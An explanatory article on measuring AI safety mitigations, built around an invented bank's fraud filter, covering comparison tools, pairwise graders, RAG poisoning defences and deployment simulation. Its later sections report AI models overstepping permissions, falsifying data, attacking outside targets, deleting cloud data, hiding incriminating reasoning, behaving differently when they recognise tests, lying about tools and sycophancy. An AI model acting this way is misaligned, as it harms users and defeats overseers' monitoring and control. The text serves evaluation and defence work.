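The monitor gave none of those cases its top severity grade. But when OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave fewer than half of the severe cases their proper grade, though it still flagged 95% of them at the next level down or higher. Someone looking for new kinds of failure should therefore read cases with mid-level grades as well as the most severe ones.

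### Severity weights and hard limits

The bank could weight each category by how much damage it does. If it counts helping someone rob a vulnerable relative as 5 ordinary failures, the weighted total rises from 68 without the warning to 85 with it, so the warning makes the overall result worse instead of better.

People will disagree about the weight of 5, but the bank can make this easier to settle by calculating the weight at which the result changes. The warning prevented 23 failures in the other categories and caused 8 in this one, so it does more harm than good if one failure here is worse than about 2.9 elsewhere. The fraud team may be unable to choose between weights of 5 and 10, but it doesn't need to, because both are above 2.9 and lead to the same decision.

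With any fixed weight, however, enough small gains can outweigh a grave loss. If the bank won't accept that trade, it needs a hard limit, such as a failure rate below 1% in this category regardless of the results in others, and enough prompts to check it. With 30 prompts and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Getting that bound below 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure. A grave category therefore needs many more prompts than its share of real requests suggests, and the bank can adjust for the extra prompts when it calculates an overall rate.

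A limit of this kind can also rule out both versions. Even without the warning, the assistant failed on 2 of the 30 prompts about relatives, which would be unlikely if its true failure rate were below 1%. Removing the warning would undo the damage it caused, but the bank would still have to fix the original weakness.

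## Reading side-by-side reports case by case

The invented bank can see from counts by category where its results got worse, but somebody has to read the replies to find out why. Evaluation tools help by showing the two runs side by side and picking out the cases that changed. They also summarize each change with a label or an average, and both are easy to misread.

### Comparing two runs in Microsoft Foundry

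Foundry has an older web portal, which Microsoft now calls classic, and a newer one, and their comparison reports differ. In the classic portal, the bank would select both runs and open the dashboard view, which has a chart of the scores and a table of individual test cases. It would then hover over the unfiltered run and set it as the baseline. The "Show delta" switch displays how far each score is from the baseline's, and "Show only difference" hides the rows that are the same in every run.

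The classic portal matches results by the name testers give each grading criterion. Microsoft warns that the platform can't compare scores directly if the names differ. The bank would have this problem if someone typed "fraud severity" for one run and "fraud harm" for the other.

Hiding unchanged rows leaves less to read, but it also hides failures that the mitigation didn't fix. If a row counted as changed only when its result switched between pass and fail, the report would show 40 of the bank's 500 harmful prompts. It would hide the 30 that failed in both runs, including 10 of the 12 whose replies scored 6 or 7 with the filter on.

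In the new portal, the bank selects its runs and clicks "Compare". Microsoft says this view runs t-tests and gives each result a coloured label, which shows the sample size and p-value when hovered over. Foundry doesn't save the view, so the bank should copy the figures before closing it. The new portal's instructions don't mention the two difference switches, but Microsoft says people can keep using the classic portal for anything the new one doesn't support yet. According to an answer on Microsoft's forum, Microsoft hasn't announced a retirement date for the classic portal, but that answer doesn't commit Microsoft to keeping it.

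| Foundry label | p-value | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| ImprovedStrong | 0.001 or less | Desired |
| ImprovedWeak | Above 0.001, up to 0.05 | Desired |
| DegradedStrong | 0.001 or less | Wrong |
| DegradedWeak | Above 0.001, up to 0.05 | Wrong |
| ChangedStrong | 0.001 or less | Neither direction is better |
| ChangedWeak | Above 0.001, up to 0.05 | Neither direction is better |
| Inconclusive | 0.05 or more, or too few examples | Any |

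"Strong" and "Weak" describe the p-value, not the size of the change. With 100,000 prompts in each run, a drop in the failure rate from 12% to 11.5% would count as ImprovedStrong. A smaller change can even get a stronger label than a larger one. The next table shows the labels that a t-test on pass rates would give the bank's own results.

| Invented results | Change | Paired test | Unpaired test |
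|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on harmful prompts | Down 4 points | ImprovedWeak (p = 0.0015) | ImprovedWeak (p = 0.03) |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | Up 3 points | DegradedStrong (p = 0.0005) | DegradedWeak (p = 0.01) |

The smaller change gets the stronger label under a paired test, because fewer individual results changed in opposite directions. Both labels are weak if the test is unpaired. Microsoft's instructions for the comparison view don't specify which test it uses. The bank can find out by exporting the individual results, running both tests, and checking which p-value matches the one on the screen.

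Foundry can also test an AI agent automatically whenever developers change its code. Microsoft says the resulting report includes confidence intervals and a "pairwise" comparison. "Pairwise" here means the software compares agents two at a time, so we can't tell from the word whether the test pairs the results for each prompt.

A category labeled inconclusive may still have changed. A category of 20 prompts in which failures rose from 1 to 4 would get this label, and so would two runs of the same assistant. To claim that nothing important changed, the bank needs a test against a margin, like the one it used for refusals.

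Developers who retrieve the results with their own software can get more detail. Microsoft's *EvalRunResultCompareItem interface* lists the estimated size of the change alongside the p-value. Microsoft's *TreatmentEffectType type* has separate values for "TooFewSamples" and "Inconclusive", which the portal combines. A team that sees "TooFewSamples" knows to add prompts before drawing any conclusion.

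The bank also has to decide whether a rise or a fall in the refusal rate is an improvement. It wants more refusals of harmful requests and fewer of harmless ones, so neither direction would be right for a single metric covering both sets. Running the two sets as separate evaluations avoids this problem.

### The jailbreak defect rate

The classic portal can also calculate a jailbreak defect rate. The bank would run its assistant on a set of harmful prompts, then again on the same prompts with a jailbreak added to the first message. The rate is the percentage of cases in which the jailbreak raised the severity score for at least one kind of harm. The "baseline" is the set of prompts without the jailbreak, not the assistant without a mitigation. To see how a filter affects the rate, the bank needs to run both sets of prompts with the filter off and then with it on, four runs in all.

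Foundry calculates the rate only when the datasets are the same size, every run includes the content risk metrics, and the criterion names match. Two sets of 500 prompts can still contain different prompts, so the bank should check that each pair of cases uses the same prompt.

A lower jailbreak defect rate doesn't always mean a safer assistant. Suppose a request scores 2 on its own and 5 with a jailbreak. A bad new system prompt raises the plain score to 5 and leaves the jailbreak score at 5. The case no longer counts as a defect, although one reply is worse and neither is better. Conversely, if a mitigation lowers the plain score from 3 to 0 and the jailbreak score from 3 to 1, both replies are safer, but the case becomes a defect. The bank should publish the failure rates from all four runs next to the jailbreak defect rate.

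Counting a rise in any kind of harm also makes the rate sensitive to noise. If each of four scores rose by chance in 3% of cases, independently of the others, about 11% of cases would count as defects even if the jailbreak did nothing. A null run on the plain prompts would measure this noise.

### Google's LLM Comparator

Foundry's safety graders score each reply separately. LLM Comparator, the Google tool, works with a grader model that compares two replies to the same test input and picks the better one. The replies can come from different models or, as in many mitigation tests, from one model with two different prompts.

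The grader chooses one of seven verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the software turns the verdict into a score. In the main example from Kahng and colleagues, the grader rates each pair six times and the software averages the scores. Users can see a histogram of these averages, as well as the average score and win rate for each category of prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

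The tool also sorts the grader's reasons into themes. A language model condenses the reasons for each verdict into short points, then proposes a few labels, such as "Avoids harmful content". The tool assigns each point to any label with a similar meaning. It repeats both steps, proposing labels and assigning points, with the unmatched points until there are ten labels. For each label, it counts how often the grader preferred each version.

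These themes are useful for finding common differences but could easily miss a rare danger. In tests on ten pairs of models, the ten labels covered only about 43% of the points, and two standard clustering methods did only slightly better. The summary for each prompt also leaves out the minority's reasons. If four of six ratings favour one reply and two favour the other because the first contains a dangerous detail, the summary will omit that detail, and the bank would have to read the individual ratings to find it.

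Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on their own evaluations, in sessions of about 45 minutes that included interviews and a tutorial. Some began by reading individual replies. One of them hid the scores and tried to predict them, and another read low-scoring examples partly to check that the grader was right. Others searched for known problems, such as refusals containing "I'm sorry". Some participants ran new searches based on the themes. One followed a theme about conciseness to a group of irrelevant replies only one or two words long.

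In a survey of 26 people who had used the tool repeatedly, 18 said they often or always spent time reading individual prompts and replies. When asked whether the tool helped them confidently discern differences between models, 20 of the 24 who answered said it did. The survey covered regular users at the company that built the tool, so it probably overstates how useful a newcomer would find it. It also measured respondents' confidence, not whether their conclusions were correct.

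The public version of Kahng and colleagues' software no longer seems to be maintained. A copy of its GitHub page has a notice that the owner archived the repository on 12 February 2026 and made it read-only. SourcePulse's *llm-comparator by PAIR-code*, an entry in a software directory, also lists the software as inactive. A bank could still run the existing code, but it may not get fixes for bugs or security problems.

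### Biases in pairwise graders

A pairwise grader may prefer a reply because of its position. The usual remedy is to swap the order in half the ratings, as Kahng and colleagues do. Suppose the grader's real preference for the candidate is d, and it gives whichever reply comes first a bonus of b. It then scores the candidate d + b when the candidate comes first and d − b when it comes second:

average = ((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d

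The bonus cancels only if it is the same size in both orders, and the sizes may differ near the ends of the scale. Averaging also hides disagreement between the two orders, because ratings of +1 and −1 average to 0, just as two ties do. The bank should therefore keep the separate ratings and have a person read any pair whose winner changes with the order.

Pairwise graders may also favour longer replies, or replies in a style like their own. Swapping the order can't correct either bias, because each reply keeps its length and style. In a demonstration that Kahng and colleagues provide with the software, the grader compared two versions of Google's Gemma model, and its reasons were mostly about the amount of detail. The bank should ask the grader which reply is less harmful, check whether the result holds for pairs of similar length, and repeat some of the grading with a model from another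 developer.

Pairwise grading is more useful for a new system prompt than for the bank's filter, because a stock message is obviously safer than a scam script.

### An order for reading the bank's cases

The bank can't read all 1,000 pairs of replies with equal care, so it should start with the ones most likely to change its decision.

| Invented cases, in reading order | Number | What to find out |
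|---|---|---|
| Newly broken harmful prompts | 10 | Did the reply really get worse, and does it happen again? |
| Replies scoring 6 or 7 with the filter | 12 | Could a criminal use this, and why did the filter let it through? |
| New refusals of harmless prompts | 17 | Should the customer have received an answer? |
| Random sample of the rest | 60 or more | Did the grader miss anything? |

Two of the severe replies are also newly broken, so the first three groups contain 37 different prompts.

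The newly broken prompts come first because the mitigation may have broken them. At this bank it probably didn't, since the filter doesn't write replies. In the bank's null run, 20 results changed even though the assistant hadn't, or about 10 in each direction if they split evenly, so 10 new failures are about what chance would produce. If the mitigation were a new system prompt instead, the 10 failures might share a cause, such as an instruction that the assistant misunderstands.

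Reviewers should read the draft as well as the request for each new refusal. The filter blocked only 15 harmless requests, so the assistant itself must have refused at least 2 of the 17. Some of the blocked drafts may have contained more detail about a scam than an honest customer needed, in which case blocking them was correct.

The random sample is the only item on this list that can reveal harmful replies that passed in both runs. The bank could draw 60 of the 430 prompts in that group and read both replies to each. If every filtered reply in the sample were harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share would be about 5%, so around 20 of the 430 filtered replies could still be harmful. The sample should also include a few of the 20 remaining prompts that failed in both runs and some harmless prompts that got an answer.

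### Labelling and recording cases

Reviewers who know which version wrote a reply may judge it more kindly or more harshly. Someone outside the filter team should prepare the replies, remove the scores and version names, and shuffle them. That person should also leave out the stock messages, which would reveal the filtered version. Reviewers should see one reply at a time, because a mild reply can look harmless next to a terrible one. For a blocked harmless request, reviewers can judge the draft without learning what the filter did.

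Reviewers would also know too much if the pile contained only newly broken cases, because they would know that the grader had failed half of the replies and that the filtered version had written those. Adding the 30 fixed cases solves this, because the failures then come from both versions.

Reviewers also need to read the fixed cases to correct the totals fairly. Suppose they read only the 10 newly broken cases and decide that 4 of the filtered replies were harmless. The bank might then lower the filtered version's failures from 40 to 36, or from 8% to 7.2%, and leave the baseline at 60. But the grader may have made the same mistake on the baseline's failures, which nobody checked. The bank should revise its totals only after reviewers have checked both versions in the same way.

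For each case, the bank should record:

- the case number and category, with a link to the saved replies and the filter's decision
- each reviewer's verdict and severity score, from before they discussed the case
- the agreed verdict, and who settled any disagreement
- the likely cause, chosen from a short list such as a real change, chance, a grader error or a badly written prompt
- what happens next, such as repeating the prompt, correcting the grader's instructions or adding the case to the regression set

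Two people should label each reply independently. They should choose the likely cause only after the version names are restored, because they need the filter's log to identify it.

### Prevented and introduced failures

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets an attacker plant false answers by adding passages to the collection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defences against this attack. They saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned documents and defence off or on.

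With the poisoned documents, they counted prevented failures, in which the defence removed the attacker's answer, separately from introduced failures, in which the answer appeared only with the defence on. If P and J are the shares of all questions in each group, then:

net reduction = P − J = failure rate without the defence − failure rate with it

The table gives their results for 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. An answer counted as a failure if it contained the attacker's text.

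| Defence | Poisoned passages per question | Failures without defence | Prevented | Introduced | Failures with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 1 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| TrustRAG | 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 96 | 65 | 1 | 32 |

With one poisoned passage, someone could truthfully report that TrustRAG stopped a third of the successful attacks, although the total number of failures didn't change. The bank could similarly report that half of the 60 prompts that failed before didn't fail in its filtered run, but with 10 new failures, the total fell by only a third.

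Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures it had apparently prevented, but only 6 of the 20 it had apparently introduced. In the other 14 apparent new failures, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim to question or reject it. By their reading, TrustRAG prevented 10 more failures than it introduced among these pairs, whereas the automatic count had shown no net benefit.

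Reading only the changed pairs probably still missed part of the benefit. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim, failures fell by 24, from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. Some of the extra improvement may come from pairs hidden by looking only at changed results, in which both answers mentioned the claim but only the undefended one endorsed it. The judge's mistakes could also account for some of the extra improvement, and it was uncertain about 9 undefended answers and 10 defended ones.

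In a blinded check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with human labels in 64 of the 69 cases where both gave a definite verdict on endorsement. Dahal and Xiong supplied the human labels, so an outside check would be more convincing. It is also unclear whether TrustRAG keeps the system useful, because on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of the defended answers were correct.

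The simplest defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, made the attack more successful. With one poisoned passage, the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on another set of questions.

Dahal and Xiong also show how a comparison with clean documents can mislead, much as the jailbreak defect rate can. By the automatic count, TrustRAG left failures with one poisoned passage at 60 but added 12 failures on clean documents. The gap between poisoned and clean results therefore shrank by 12 points, which could look like better protection, but it shrank only because results without an attack got worse.

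### Checking a published table

Readers of a system card usually can't read the individual cases, but they can check how strong a conclusion the comparison table supports. A missing detail is a reason to give small differences less weight, but it doesn't prove that a mitigation failed.

1. Identify the version and safeguards behind each column. If the model and its filters both changed, the table can't show which one helped.
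2. Turn every score into a failure rate. A rise in safe responses from 98% to 99% looks tiny, but it cuts failures in half.
3. Find the number of prompts and the number of attempts at each. With 40 prompts and one attempt, a single reply moves the score by 2.5 points.
4. Check whether the developer reran the older version for this table. If its score differs from the one in the previous card, as GPT-5.4's did on HealthBench, the test conditions or the model snapshot have probably changed.
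5. Look up what any arrows, colours or bold type mean. They may mark a p-value, a large change or just the highest number in the row. A claim that two versions are "on par" should come with a margin or an interval for the difference.
6. Look for results on harmless requests from the same categories. Without them, extra refusals could explain the whole improvement.
7. Read the most serious categories before the average, and compare the list of categories with the previous card's to see whether any are missing or have new names.
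8. Check whether people reviewed the grader's verdicts for both versions, and whether they knew which version they were reading.
9. Look for separate counts of prevented and introduced failures. If the bank published only its totals of 60 and 40, the number of newly broken prompts could be anything from 0 to 40.

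## Checking the result on real traffic

The invented bank's 1,000 prompts are its testers' guess at what customers will ask. After launch, customers will also send requests that nobody thought to test, and the filter may do better or worse on those.

Real use can also last longer than a test. In September 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra as the model behind dots, its always-on agents. It gave the agent chains of office tasks, and the agent's permissions often changed between tasks. OpenAI flagged the agent for moderately overstepping its permissions in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks in a chain and 19.7% of samples with twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the twelve-task figure would have been about 14%. Later tasks may therefore be riskier than early ones, although chance could also explain the gap.

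Some users also rephrase a blocked request and try again. Suppose the bank's filter stops 20 harmful replies in a month, ten of the blocked users rephrase, and four of them get what they wanted. The filter has prevented 16 harmful outcomes, but a test with one attempt per prompt would show 20.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had a second copy of the model classify each transcript as real use or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as a prompt that read like an exam question.

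Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering, because a copy may recognize a test afterwards even if the model didn't notice at the time. In two groups of tests for deception and cheating, 1.2% and 26.8% of samples contained explicit reasoning that someone was testing the model's alignment, compared with 0.018% of samples from real conversations.

It is harder to show that awareness of being evaluated changes what a model does. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour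 substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited it. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute is cautious about that explanation because, in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

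A before-and-after comparison is most likely to mislead when the mitigation changes how often the model recognises a test. If safety training makes a model more likely to recognise test prompts, its measured failure rate could fall much further than its failure rate in use. Testers should measure how often the model recognises the test in both runs. The bank's filter can't cause this problem, because it leaves the assistant unchanged.

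### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add a grader for any that matter.
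4. Freeze all the graders and calculate the share of replies that each one flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

The conversations contain few signs of a test because the prompts are real. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations.

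The simulation will never match real use exactly, so it is better to simulate the old model too and compare the two simulations. Suppose that in real use the old model breaks a policy in 50 of every 100,000 replies and the new one in 70, but the simulation misses a fifth of violations by either model. The simulated rates are 40 and 56, which still show the correct 40% rise. Comparing the new model's simulated rate of 56 with the old model's real rate of 50 would show a rise of only 12%. Comparing two simulations corrects only for errors that change both models' rates by the same proportion.

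To test its filter, the bank only needs to pass saved replies from past conversations through it and count what it blocks.

An organisation without past conversations could start from public ones, though these are a rough guide at best. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less.

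### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

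| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate, but the last was badly wrong. OpenAI forecast that calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this and most of the other large errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They tested for such differences by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any gap from the real rates must come from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect copy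 of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well as assuming it would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better when behaviour changed a lot. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's tests on hard prompts across three model updates. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the hard-prompt tests in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard-prompt tests 9 times, both little better than chance.

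On its web page, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues add that they registered a first set before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a revised set the day before they looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the results, but a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 wouldn't have had those forecasts.

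### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after its July 2026 release by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations and comparing simulations of the two models. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful mental health replies would fall. It tested both changes with a two-sided Fisher exact test, which calculates the probability of a split between the models at least as uneven as the observed one if both had the same rate. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

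OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, with a median error of 1.2 times. The forecast rise in sexual content is larger than that, at 1.4 times, but the simulation got the direction of change wrong for this category in all three earlier updates. OpenAI has changed the simulation significantly since then, so the new forecast may be better, but the earlier results are a good reason to wait for the real rate.

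In one of those misses, the forecast was wrong about the rate but may have been right about the model. Williams and colleagues found that the real rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38. The hard prompts also pointed to a fall. A later simulation of GPT-5.2, apparently using conversations from the period when it was in use, gave a rate of 100, close to the real one. This suggests that much of the rise came from a change in what people were asking for, although a change in the simulation could also explain part of the higher simulated rate. If GPT-5.1 would have produced just as much disallowed content in response to the new requests, the change of model did not cause the rise.

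OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much that the rates it now measured in real use were no longer comparable. It says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future. A developer can keep these checks possible by saving the simulated replies and a working copy of the old graders. It can then regrade the saved replies if only the graders change, or run the old graders on real traffic if the way of generating replies changes.

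### What replaying one reply misses

In a replayed conversation, the old model has written every reply except the last. Suppose the bank tries a new system prompt that makes its assistant refuse suspicious requests early. A fraudster who spent ten minutes working up to a scam script with the old assistant would probably have given up on the new one after a minute. But the replay starts at the tenth minute and includes the old assistant's helpful replies, so it could understate the benefit of the prompt. For a model that gradually encourages users to depend on it, replaying one reply could understate the harm. This might partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several replies.

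The sample also leaves out some users and conversations. OpenAI's validation excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A new feature may attract requests that don't appear in past conversations.

Very rare failures need other tests. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of a million.

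### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent might delete files or send data to someone. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

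OpenAI used this method in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol finish each one. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, since the p-value is about 0.0002 even if the two models were never flagged on the same task.

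Another reason for caution is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, but OpenAI couldn't exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

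OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because OpenAI detected less of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra also did better in tests that counted its actions, such as whether it attacked a decoy system, so weaker detection seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

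OpenAI later repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, on 50,319 tasks. The monitor flagged 42 severe cases, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall figures again did not show increases in some categories. Astra had more flags for searching for credentials, and GPT-6 Sol had more for moving data out of the systems it was working in.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not prevent the release.

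The offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs on prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update.

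By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy. It would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update, because OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these.

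The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, so judging it partly by the same kind of rating was a little like testing a filter on the cases used to build it. This change and others had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The bank could make a similar mistake. Suppose the filter's stock message tells customers to call a helpline that closes at six. A customer who has just given her passcode to a fraudster might ask for help at midnight and get that message. The bank's test would count this as one refusal of a harmless request, just as it would count a blocked question about card skimming. The bank wouldn't learn about the closed helpline from the refusal rate, however many prompts it ran, but someone trying the assistant late at night might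 notice it immediately.

OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements look good. Turning a vague concern into a measurement before launch would also help. If a few testers feel that something is wrong with a new version, they can save the replies that bothered them, write 50 prompts like the ones that produced them, and have people compare both versions' replies without knowing which is which.

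The third step of deployment simulation, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, might have caught the problem. Williams and colleagues report that this search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one example, and they ran the search afterwards. Their 20 categories include emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not everyday flattery.

### Releasing in stages

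A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, while the rest keep the old one. The bank could turn on the filter for a random 10% of customers and compare them with the other 90% over the same weeks. Comparing this month with last month would be much less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of that variation.

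The bank should randomly assign customers, rather than individual messages, to the old unfiltered system or the new filtered one. Otherwise a fraudster could resend a blocked request until it reached the old system, and the bank would count his success against that system.

The bank will learn little about rare harms from the first stage. Suppose 5,000 conversations a week go through the filter, and one in 1,000 contains a harmful request. At the rates in its test, the bank should expect 0.4 harmful replies a week with the filter and 0.6 without it. But a fault that affects one conversation in 500, such as the filter blocking every message that contains a foreign address, would show up about ten times in the first week.

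Harmful replies about self-harm may also have been too rare for OpenAI to detect an increase in its online experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments showed no increase, although the share of unsafe messages in simulated conversations had tripled. In real use of earlier GPT-5 models, about 5 in 100,000 replies were harmful in this way. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per 100,000 with 80% power would take about 157,000 graded replies for each version, so a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

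Before any customer gets the filter, the bank should write down what would make it turn the filter off. For example, it might do so if customers with the filter complain about blocked messages at twice the rate of other customers, or if replies take more than three seconds on average. Without limits set in advance, people who want the release to succeed can explain away each bad result.

Checking the results often makes false alarms more likely. If the filter has no effect on complaints, and the bank runs an ordinary test at a threshold of 0.05 after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.016 for each of five checks brings the overall chance back to 5%. The bank could also use the tests that Arnold and colleagues designed for continuous checking. As when testing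 many categories, these stricter rules are better suited to claiming a benefit than to looking for harm.

The bank also needs a tested way to undo the change. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt within hours, but took about a day to restore the old model safely. Turning off an output filter should be quicker, but the bank should practise on a few test accounts and confirm that the old behaviour returns. Turning off the filter also removes its protection against fraud. If the filter is blocking too many customers, the bank could instead have staff review the blocked messages until the developers fix it.

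### When logged incidents rise

After the full release, the bank will probably count incidents in its logs. That count depends on how many incidents occur and how many of them the bank detects:

logged incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose the assistant used to give 100 harmful replies a month, and the bank's monitoring caught 30% of them. The filter reduces harmful replies to 67 a month, but the bank improves its monitoring at the same time and now catches 60%. The number of harmful replies logged rises from 30 to about 40, although the actual number has fallen by a third.

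Developers often improve their monitoring when they release something new. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the kinds of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11 and extended its monitoring to all tool use by customers, so the total number of flags could rise even if Astra behaved exactly like its predecessor. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI avoided this problem by using the same monitor for both models.

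The bank can do the same by running its new monitoring on saved conversations from before the release. If it hasn't kept those, it can run the old monitoring alongside the new for a month or two and compare only the old monitoring's counts with those from earlier months. Customer reports need similar care, because a newspaper story about chatbot fraud could double the number of complaints even if the assistant hasn't changed.
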